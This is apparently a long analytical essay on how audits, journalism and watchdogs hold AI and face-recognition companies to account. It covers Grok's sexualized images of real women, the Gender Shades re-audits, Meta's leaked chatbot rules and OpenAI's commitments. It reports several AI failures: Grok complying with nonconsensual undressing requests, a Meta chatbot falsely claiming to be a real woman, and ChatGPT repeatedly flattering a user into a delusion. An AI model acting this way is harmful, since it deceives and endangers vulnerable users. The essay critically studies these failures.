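After the January 14 announcement, @Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. A repeat audit that counts only the skimpiest clothing could therefore show an improvement even though users still make unwanted images of the same women.

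The second measurement does not cover the private versions of Grok. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters tested these by prompting. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on January 14–16 and 29 of 43 on January 27–28. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few requests, chance alone could produce a gap of about 17 points. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

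These results are hard to reconcile with the companies' statement to the Privacy Commissioner that the private products had the same protections as @Grok from January 14. The reporters did not request full nudity, and they can't say how often ordinary users make requests like theirs. But they showed that the safeguard usually failed against people who did not hide what they wanted. xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

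AI Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on January 19. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some of the images showed invented adults, which xAI permits. Outsiders can see a private conversation only if a user shares the link, so users had probably chosen to share these, and people may share explicit results more often than dull ones. The sample is good evidence that Grok could still make sexual images, but it can't reliably show how much of Grok's private use was sexual.

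Some of the worst images may never have been posted on X, and a sample of @Grok's posts would miss those regardless of its size. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the foundation's researchers had seen topless images of girls on a dark web forum, where users attributed them to Grok.

The evidence from mid-2026 was mixed. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* recounts a WIRED investigation that went through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of real women. The material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about them. Those complaints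 are useful evidence because these users had reason to want the filters to fail.

In June the Privacy Commissioner listed further safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and a ban on free accounts making images in one part of the app. The Commissioner concluded that X and xAI had still not shown that their safeguards worked.

### What made X act

The two largest studies can't have caused the January restrictions, because they appeared eight days after the second restriction. Bouchaud's and Oh's counts came early enough to have contributed. But by the time Bouchaud published, French authorities had opened an investigation, and X and xAI had, by their own account, been working on the problem for a week.

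X's management had a commercial reason to do little about the images. Its head of product announced record engagement on January 6, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 posts on January 7 and 8 in which Musk celebrated or shared news of Grok's growth and features. The paywall followed immediately. It left the ability to make the images in place and gave anyone who wanted them a reason to subscribe.

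The second step suggests that legal risk was a major concern for X. The company announced that it would stop Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to limit the block to those places. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* likewise attributes the change to pressure from European regulators.

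The gap between the public and private products is weaker evidence for the same explanation. AI Forensics argues that xAI left harmful features on Grok's website because the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not the website. Ofcom similarly decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). But images on a public account also embarrass a company more than private ones, so X would have had reason to deal with @Grok first even without a regulator involved.

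Public outrage and legal threats are hard to separate, since the outrage prompted governments to act so quickly. Victims' complaints and the images themselves were enough to start the outrage before anyone had published a count. Bouchaud's figures may have made the problem harder to dismiss as a few isolated cases, but the record does not show that they changed X's decision.

Official investigations later made clearer use of the counts. The Privacy Commissioner cited the figures from AI Forensics and CCDH but took no position on the exact volume. The Commissioner concluded that the images existed, and based this partly on the companies not denying it. X and xAI rejected the Commissioner's recommendation to suspend Grok's image generator, but agreed to annual independent audits of all three versions of Grok. The audits would include statistics on how well the safeguards work, and would cover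 the private use that outside researchers cannot sample. Ofcom narrowed its investigation in October to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and the investigation was still open in the middle of that month.

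## Repeating an audit to see whether companies improved: Gender Shades

AI Forensics measured Grok's images before and after X's first restrictions, but it had no unrestricted product to compare them with. Two audits of face software, published before 2020, came closer to isolating the effect of public criticism. The first, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested products from three companies, whose names and scores then appeared in the press. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford, but by the time the paper came out she had joined Microsoft, one of the three companies. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

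### 1,270 politicians' faces

The products took a photograph of a face and returned "male" or "female". IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold this feature to developers through APIs, along with other tools for analyzing faces. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* recounts that Buolamwini was building an art installation that tracked people's heads when she found that the tracking software was unreliable on darker-skinned people. It worked so poorly that her team had a lighter-skinned member give the demonstrations. Gender was convenient to test because the products allowed only two answers, so errors were easy to count.

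The usual sets of test photographs could hide such a failure. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the people in one commonly used set and 7.4 percent in another. A product that got a third of them wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy on the first set.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the set.

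When the researchers ran the test in April and May 2017, the products labeled 88 to 94 percent of all faces correctly. But they mislabeled 21 to 35 percent of the darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1 percent of the lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the products were wrong about 47 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

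The African portraits were lower quality on average than the European ones, which might have explained the difference. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. They found the same pattern there. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 24 percent of darker-skinned women.

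The audit exposed a serious fault but refuted no safety claim, because the companies had made hardly any. None of the three documented how accurate its product was on existing gender tests. Microsoft warned in its documentation that the service "may not always be 100% precise", and the terms for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

### Private notice, public names

On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them. Computer security researchers similarly warn a software maker about a flaw before they publish it. The companies' names became public on February 9, 2018, in a New York Times article that Business Standard reprinted as *Facial recognition is accurate, but only if you are a white man* (2018). IBM and Microsoft sent the researchers statements saying they were working on the problem, but Megvii did not reply.

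All three companies then released new versions: IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. These counts fit the announcement dates if they start from the private notice in December, which would put IBM's release two weeks after the New York Times article.

Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the audit in *Actionable Auditing*, running the same faces through the new versions on August 21, 2018. They also tested Amazon's Rekognition and the product of Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The gap in this table is the highest error rate minus the lowest among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

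| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 points |

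The set contained about 271 darker-skinned women, so IBM's product misclassified 94 of them in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Microsoft's errors fell from about 56 women to four. Chance can't account for changes this large, especially since the auditors used the same photographs both times. The products improved on this test without getting worse at classifying lighter-skinned men.

### Whether the audit caused the improvement

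IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. But IBM also told the researchers it had already spent nine months on its new version. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT Media Lab that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although the company had used Buolamwini's questions to check it. Nine months before February 2018 was around the time of the original test, half a year before IBM saw the results.

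The pattern of IBM's errors supports Puri's account. The number of darker-skinned women its product misclassified fell by about half, while errors on the other three groups combined fell from about 60 faces to about 10, based on the auditors' overall error rates. If IBM had rebuilt the product in response to the audit, errors on darker-skinned women would probably have fallen by the larger proportion. The audit may have influenced the final checks or the release date, but IBM probably would have released a better version anyway.

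The evidence that the audit influenced companies is stronger for Microsoft and Megvii, which had six months to respond and nearly closed their gaps, but it is still incomplete. Microsoft had told the researchers by February that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, without saying when. Megvii released its new version a day after Microsoft's, too soon to have built it in response to Microsoft's release. Both companies could have been responding to the audit, or to the same technical advances and customer demand.

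The original audit did not name Amazon or Kairos, and both had large gaps in 2018. Nobody had tested their products on these faces in 2017, and the auditors acknowledged that they therefore could not compare rates of improvement. Amazon's product was wrong about 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women in 2018. If its error rate for them had been 50 percent in 2017, it would have fallen slightly more than IBM's, and if it had been 31.4 percent, it would not have improved at all. The auditors' conclusion that the audit had been much more effective at reducing disparities in the named products than in the others was too strong.

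Kairos was also a poor example of a company unaffected by the first audit, since its chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The auditors chose Kairos partly because of that response, and Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police. Companies chosen for these reasons may differ from the original three in ways unrelated to being named in the first audit.

Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that Amazon did not respond directly to the findings and that a retest a couple of months later found no improvement. This suggests that notifying a company privately doesn't reliably produce a quick fix. It is weak evidence that public naming produces one, because Microsoft and Megvii had needed about six months.

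Companies might also have improved more on the test than on other faces. The auditors did not give any company the photographs before the repeat audit, but the paper described their sources and the portraits were on public websites, so a company could have rebuilt the set and trained its software on it. IBM assembled a similar set to test its new version, which is legitimate, and there is no evidence that any company trained on such a set. A second set of faces, from countries the auditors had not disclosed, would have shown whether the gains carried over to other faces.

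To settle whether naming companies made them improve their products, the auditors would have needed to test every company several times before contacting any of them, to see how fast each product was already improving. They could then have randomly chosen which companies to name immediately and which to name a year later, and kept testing them all on undisclosed faces. Because every company would eventually have been named, none would have been permanently protected from criticism.

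Five companies would still have been too few. There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so even if naming had no effect, the three named companies would be the three most improved one time in ten. With eight companies and four named, the chance that the named companies would be the four most improved would be one in 70. Enough products existed for a larger study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms for a 2019 report.

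### IBM's 3.46 percent

IBM and the auditors also disagreed about how accurate IBM's new version was. IBM reported that it misclassified 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women, but the repeat audit found 16.97 percent. The main difference was that IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent, while the auditors counted every answer. IBM had also used its own version of the image set.

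A confidence score is a number the software attaches to its answer, and a confidence threshold is the lowest score a user accepts. Raising the threshold usually removes more wrong answers than right ones, which is sensible if the user has another way to handle the photographs whose answers are rejected, but it can hide a disparity. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2017 that IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99 percent threshold would therefore have discarded more of the answers about darker-skinned women than about anyone else.

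Suppose a threshold removes 100 of the 271 answers about darker-skinned women, including 40 of the 46 errors. Six errors would remain among 171 answers, an error rate of 3.5 percent. The software would look almost as accurate as IBM claimed, but it would have given no usable answer for more than a third of the women. An error rate calculated this way means little unless the company also publishes the share of each group it left out.

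The threshold undermines IBM's best-known claim about the new version. Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial-recognition software frequently thinks you're* quotes IBM describing a "nearly tenfold increase in accuracy". That is the ratio of a 34.7 percent error rate to one of about 3.5 percent, so IBM compared the auditors' count of every answer from the old version with its own count of only the confident answers from the new one. When both versions are counted the same way, the error rate fell by half. The Mercury News (2018) was still repeating the tenfold figure that June. Unlike the original audit, the repeat audit tested a specific company claim, which was not true for a developer who used every answer.

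### Amazon and the 99 percent threshold

Amazon made a similar objection to a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of face recognition. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the test, which cost $12.33. The ACLU loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for each of the 535 members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent, to people the police had arrested.

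Matching faces is a different task from guessing gender, and small error rates matter more in matching because each search involves so many comparisons. The ACLU's test compared about 13.4 million pairs of faces, so its 28 false matches amount to roughly two per million pairs. At that rate, most members of Congress would have had at least one false match if the database had been 30 times as large.

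People of color made up 11 of the 28 falsely matched members, or 39 percent, but only 20 percent of Congress. If false matches were unrelated to race, a share that high would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The disparity is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain because it depends on only 11 people.

The ACLU used Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Amazon replied that that setting was suitable for identifying hot dogs or chairs but not suspects. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), Amazon repeated the test at 99 percent against a collection of faces 30 times as large and got no false matches. Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's tests of face recognition, agreed that the ACLU's threshold was inappropriate.

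Amazon's result shows that the threshold makes a big difference, but it doesn't show how useful Rekognition is at 99 percent. Software that never returned a match would also have no false matches. A higher threshold makes the software miss more of the people it should find, so Amazon needed to publish how often it missed them as well. The ACLU did not answer Route Fifty's questions about whether it would retest at a higher threshold and measure missed matches.

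Amazon had been inconsistent about which threshold police should use. *About-Face*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, found that an earlier Amazon blog post written with a police client had used 85 percent in an example. After the ACLU's test, an Amazon spokesperson recommended at least 95 percent, and a later Amazon blog post recommended 99. The ACLU also noted that Amazon's website showed 80 percent for checking users' identities by their faces. The firmer advice is the clearest change that followed the test, but like OpenAI's note about the delay in parental alerts, it changed only the instructions for using the product.

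Police did not necessarily follow the instructions. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold. POGO reports that Amazon had worked with the office on a system that returned a ranked list of the most likely matches, however low their scores. Its officers ran more than a thousand searches in one year, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*.

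This weakens Amazon's defense, since its known client did not use the recommended setting. But it also limits what the ACLU's count shows about police work. If a system lists the five closest faces and each person appears in the database once, at least four of the five must be wrong. Grother considered a threshold near zero acceptable when investigators have time to examine every candidate. The risk to an innocent person then depends on how well officers reject the wrong faces, which neither the ACLU nor Amazon had tested.

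Amazon brought up the confidence threshold again when the repeat audit came out. The Varsity's *U of T undergraduate co-wins prestigious research award at AIES conference* (2019) quotes the company saying that its latest version had produced "exactly zero false positive matches" at a 99 percent threshold, using photographs from parliamentary websites and a set of a million other faces. Amazon had tested face matching, so its result did not address the finding that Rekognition misclassified the gender of 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Amazon was right, however, that errors in guessing gender cannot be converted into a rate of mistaken identification. NIST's 2019 study tested matching directly and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

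These disputes would be easier to resolve if companies and critics reported results at several thresholds, including the default, the recommended setting and the one customers use. At each threshold, they would need to report the rates of wrong and missing answers for every group.

### The 2020 withdrawals

In June 2020, IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon said it would not sell the technology to police for one year, and Microsoft said it would not do so until a federal law regulated it. The announcements came within three weeks of May 25, when a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and during the protests that followed.

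The protests, rather than the accuracy audit, best explain the timing of these decisions, and they explain why three competitors acted within days of one another. Microsoft's product had done very well in the repeat audit nearly two years earlier, so inaccuracy on this test cannot explain why Microsoft paused sales. Amazon had rejected the critics' findings since 2018 and gave way only after the protests began. Even *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from the group Buolamwini founded, the Algorithmic Justice League, places the decisions in the wake of Floyd's murder and "growing opposition to biometric surveillance".

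The audits had nonetheless helped to build that opposition. Shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling to police had cited Gender Shades, as had then-Senator Kamala Harris in letters to federal agencies. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) describes Gender Shades as the earliest study of bias in commercial products already in use. The protesters' main concern was police violence, and the audits gave campaigners a documented link between that concern and products the companies could withdraw. The public evidence can't show whether the companies would have acted without that link, but it seems less likely that they would have.

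Improving accuracy is also a different aim from reducing sales to police. The ACLU opposed the use of face recognition for surveillance even if it worked well, and told Amazon that "changing the matching threshold doesn't change the danger". By that standard, a more accurate product could make things worse, because police would have more reason to use it. IBM also created a new problem in trying to fix the shortcomings the audit had exposed. It built a more varied set of faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr without knowing that IBM would use them this way.

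Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. Such pauses are hard for outsiders to check, because the companies do not have to disclose their police clients. In *Rekognition contracts and communications*, Feathers used Oregon's public records law to ask the Washington County sheriff's office for its contracts with Amazon and its emails about the original moratorium. To verify the pause nationally, a researcher would have to send similar requests to thousands of police departments.

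According to the Algorithmic Justice League, by 2023, five years after the audit, IBM no longer made facial recognition or analysis software. Microsoft had decided to retire gender classification, along with tools that were supposed to infer emotions and age. Microsoft went further than the auditors' accuracy test could have required, since its error rate for darker-skinned women had already fallen to 1.5 percent.

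The original audit also cannot be run a third time in full, because two of its three products have been withdrawn. The Algorithmic Justice League has stopped distributing the photographs because EU privacy law now protects many of them. It said it would instead release the products' original answers, which would let other researchers recheck the 2018 calculations but not test a newer product on the same faces.

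## Reporting from leaked documents and users' accounts

The audits of face software measured how often the products were wrong, but they could not show what IBM or Amazon had known beforehand or who had decided that the products were good enough to sell. Reporters can sometimes learn this from employees and leaked documents. They can also obtain conversations that people had with a chatbot for their own reasons.

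### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual roleplay with users of all ages and that some played sexualized underage characters, according to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026). A company can respond to such a report by saying that the software malfunctioned.

That answer became much harder to give after Reuters published *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* on August 14, 2025. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had seen an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's assistant and its other chatbots. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell a shirtless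 eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece", but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages allowing flirtation and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualizes children. He conceded that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version of the document.

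Meta's defense that the material was "erroneous" is weak. A slip might explain one bad example, but someone had thought about the subject carefully enough to draw a line at age 13. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Some of those people may not have read every page, but their approval shows that the behavior had passed Meta's own review, which no black-box test could establish.

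Meta could also say that the passages were out of date, but only because it had just deleted them. Its best point about context is the document's own caveat that acceptable answers are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The rules therefore show what Meta permitted, not how often its bots flirted with children. The Journal's report shows that sexual roleplay happened, but it doesn't give a failure rate either.

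### What Meta changed, and when

Several senators demanded explanations. Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, announced an investigation and asked for every version of the standards by September 19. He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect; a single leaked version cannot show the latter. A letter released by Senator Schatz's office (2025) followed on August 19. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to testify. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Meta handed over some documents, and that 44 state attorneys general also wrote to urge stronger protections for children.

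Meta's changes came over the next eight months:

| Date | What Meta did | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Deleted the rules allowing romance with children | Questions from Reuters |
| August 29, 2025 | Said it was training its AI to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm with them, and limiting their access to some characters | Reuters' report, the senators, the attorneys general, the Raine family's new lawsuit against OpenAI |
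| October 17, 2025 | Announced that parents would be able to block AI characters and see what topics their teenagers discussed | Hawley's investigation, New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta |
| January 23, 2026 | Said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide | The New Mexico trial, which opened on February 2 |
| April 2026 | Began showing parents the topics of teenagers' AI chats | A New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta in March |

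The evidence that Reuters caused the first change is about as good as outsiders get. Meta said that the deletion followed the questions, the gap was at most two weeks, and the deleted passages were among those the reporter had asked about. Stone said that Meta was already revising the document, which might suggest that Meta would have deleted the passages anyway. But Meta left other flagged passages alone, so it seems to have picked out the most embarrassing ones. Meta also made the deletion before Reuters published, so the prospect of a story was enough to prompt it. Senator Markey's office got this slightly wrong in a letter to Meta, dating the revision to when the report made the rules public.

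But deleting a rule does not retrain a chatbot. The first product change Meta announced was the training described in Reuters (2025) on August 30. Reuters' original report probably contributed a good deal to this change, because it came two weeks after the report and specifically addressed flirting. The new limits on discussing self-harm must have had another source, since the report was not about self-harm. Associated Press' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* (2025) covered both companies' changes for distressed teenagers, days after the Raine lawsuit.

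The link to the January pause is much weaker. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, a post that Meta has since updated, Mosseri and Wang (2025) explain the pause as a stopgap while the company builds a better version of its characters. By the time of the pause, five months had passed since the report, Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for minors, and Meta's trial was ten days away. Three days after the pause, New Mexico filed internal Meta messages about the chatbots. The state had obtained them through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, so Meta would have known what they contained.

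The approaching trial best explains the timing, but reporting may have mattered indirectly. New Mexico sued in December 2023 over harassment of minors by adults, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Meta released its companion chatbots only in early 2024, so they must have become an issue in the case later. The public record doesn't show whether news stories led to that.

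It is also unclear how far the chatbots' behavior had improved by 2026. Teenagers still could not use the characters in late April, according to The American Bazaar (2026), but they kept access to Meta's general assistant. The Canadian audit that year found that a filter blocked most attempts to get harmful material from Meta AI, but the audit did not test romantic conversation on teenagers' accounts.

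In August 2026, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) required Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. The order does not prove that the bots still flirted with teenagers, because the judge could order remedies for harms that were "highly probable" rather than already happening. He relied on an expert's testimony about how people can misuse the bots and gave no failure rate. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta had no deadline to comply and planned to appeal.

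The judge did reject one common objection, that users had not used the product as intended. He observed that Meta had argued at length that teenagers work hard to get around its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" when they misused its chatbots. He considered such misuse not only foreseeable but to be expected.

### Who made the decisions

The messages New Mexico filed come closer to showing who was responsible than the leaked rules do. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companions under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block it. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the AI off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused and called it "Mark's decision".

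These messages show that senior safety staff had raised the problem more than a year before reporters did. They are weaker evidence about Zuckerberg, because he wrote none of the cited documents. In the March message, an employee reports what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided. Aaj News ran the Reuters story under a headline that attributed the finding to the court, but it was the state's allegation.

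Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking", and the documents support him on one point. According to a February 2024 message, Zuckerberg thought that companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. But this doesn't account for the messages about parental controls, or the one about staff developing romantic chatbots that minors would be allowed to use. If the full record shows that Zuckerberg supported parental controls in 2024, Meta could publish the relevant messages.

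Missing context misled readers more seriously in a story about Meta's own tests. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for New Mexico, cited internal results in which chatbots broke Meta's content rules up to 67 percent of the time. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* preserves Axios' original headline, which didn't mention that the product was unreleased. Axios later changed it to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). A 67 percent failure rate would be a scandal in a product that children were using, but internal testing is meant to find such failures before release. If Meta held the product back because of the results, they are evidence that its process worked.

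### Conversations with real users

On the day it published Meta's rules, Reuters also reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had declined after a stroke. His family shared his messages with a flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", which assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He set out for the address, fell on his way to the train and died of his injuries. Horwitz found nothing in the rules that barred a bot from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting.

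Cause is harder to establish when the harm is a delusion. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times (August 2025), describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks in May, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each reply reassured him. He began to doubt the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

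Brooks gave the reporters the entire conversation, in which ChatGPT had written more than a million words. A complete log makes it hard to object that a critic has quoted a few lines out of context, because readers can see who introduced an idea, how often the user expressed doubt and what the chatbot answered. Families often have a less complete record, because the person may have deleted chats or used several accounts.

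Hill and Freedman also gave parts of the conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude and let them continue it. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had been skeptical when Brooks approached it in a new conversation. A long, credulous conversation apparently makes a chatbot more likely to go along with it, so the failure was not unique to OpenAI. Critics can use the same method to address the objection that a case is out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day before the article appeared, and anyone with the log could have given it to the new model to see whether it challenged Brooks.

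Four days before publication, OpenAI had announced that it was working to detect distress better and would remind people to take breaks during long sessions. Several outlets had by then been publishing stories about delusional users for months, including one by Hill in June, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which stories, if any, influenced the announcement. The announcement also matches Brooks's case less closely than Meta's deletion matched the questions from Reuters.

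### The people reporters don't hear from

By November 2025 The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They are not a random sample of users, because people contact a reporter when something has gone badly wrong, and the reporter looks for cases with a dramatic story and good records. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have less reason to call, and so do people who were harmed but never connected it with the chatbot. The sample can therefore overstate or understate the harm.

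The bigger gap is the lack of a comparison group. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn. Epidemiologists find that about 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of those users would have a first episode within a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would talk to it while ill. If ChatGPT caused another 8,000 cases, the total would rise by only 4 percent. Reporters could find 50 striking stories either way, so the number of stories cannot show whether ChatGPT makes psychosis more common.

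Three hundred hours of conversation with a chatbot may be a symptom of mania as well as a cause, because someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available all night. Chat logs can show whether the strange beliefs came before the heavy use. Brooks's conversation began with an ordinary question about the number pi, and ChatGPT's flattery came before his delusional belief. That is decent evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his delusion, but not that it would do the same to most people.

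In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The cases reported in the press are therefore a tiny fraction of the conversations in which a safeguard might matter. If ChatGPT handled even 1 percent of the suicidal conversations badly, that would affect about 12,000 people a week.

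The figures count signs of illness in messages, whatever the cause, so they do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. They also depend on what OpenAI's software and clinicians classify as signs of illness, and do not show how many of the same people appear week after week. A company that calls the reported cases rare is probably right about the share of users, but that does not answer a reporter who has shown that a safeguard failed someone.

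OpenAI is better placed than any reporter to find a comparison group. Like other large software companies, it tests new versions on randomly chosen users before releasing them to everyone. If signs of psychosis were more common among users who got a more flattering version than among those who kept the old one, the new version would be the likely cause, because users were assigned at random. Outside researchers could check the result if OpenAI published the rates for both groups, the definitions it used, and how long it followed each user.

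## Checking companies against their written commitments

Some critics start from promises that the companies have published in safety policies, pledges to governments and agreements with regulators. They restate each promise as something an outsider could observe, then compare it with what the company did or published afterward. This is inexpensive and requires no access to the product, whereas reporters need a leak or a user willing to hand over private conversations.

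The hard part of checking a company's promise is restating it as something outsiders can observe. In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let OpenAI restructure on the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A nonprofit kept control of the new for-profit company. One condition gave the nonprofit a year to appoint another director who does not also sit on the for-profit's board. Anyone can check this by comparing the two boards' membership lists. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the deal, regards a different condition as the most important of the 20 that California and Delaware obtained. That condition requires the for-profit's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. Outsiders can't see what a director considered, so they have to infer it from what the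 company did.

When a company breaks a promise, people have good reason to trust its next one less, but the broken promise does not prove that its product is dangerous. The company might have skipped a promised review of a harmless model. A company might also keep all its promises and still release a harmful model because the promises were too weak.

### A report card and a tracker

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published about a year after the California agreement, gives verdicts in words rather than letters. On control of the board, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". OpenAI did meet the requirements. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, so two of its 11 directors now do not also sit on the for-profit's board. The judgment about intent applies the critics'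 own standard. Bonta could have demanded a majority of separate directors but settled for one more, so the small number is a better argument against the agreement than against OpenAI's compliance.

The card concludes that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams. Its summary counts four teams dissolved since the restructuring, but its longer text spreads the same four over roughly two years, so some must have been dissolved before the agreement existed. The agreement requires the nonprofit to properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee, which is different from requiring OpenAI to keep those teams. The card cites the lost teams as evidence that the nonprofit might not be meeting this requirement. Figures for the committee's own staff and budget would be much better evidence.

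The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors multiple AI companies. In 2024, sixteen of them promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt "red line" policies for evaluating the risks of their most advanced models. In February 2025, the group found that companies had fallen short of that promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The group now runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them. OpenAI has subpoenaed the group, according to The Decoder.

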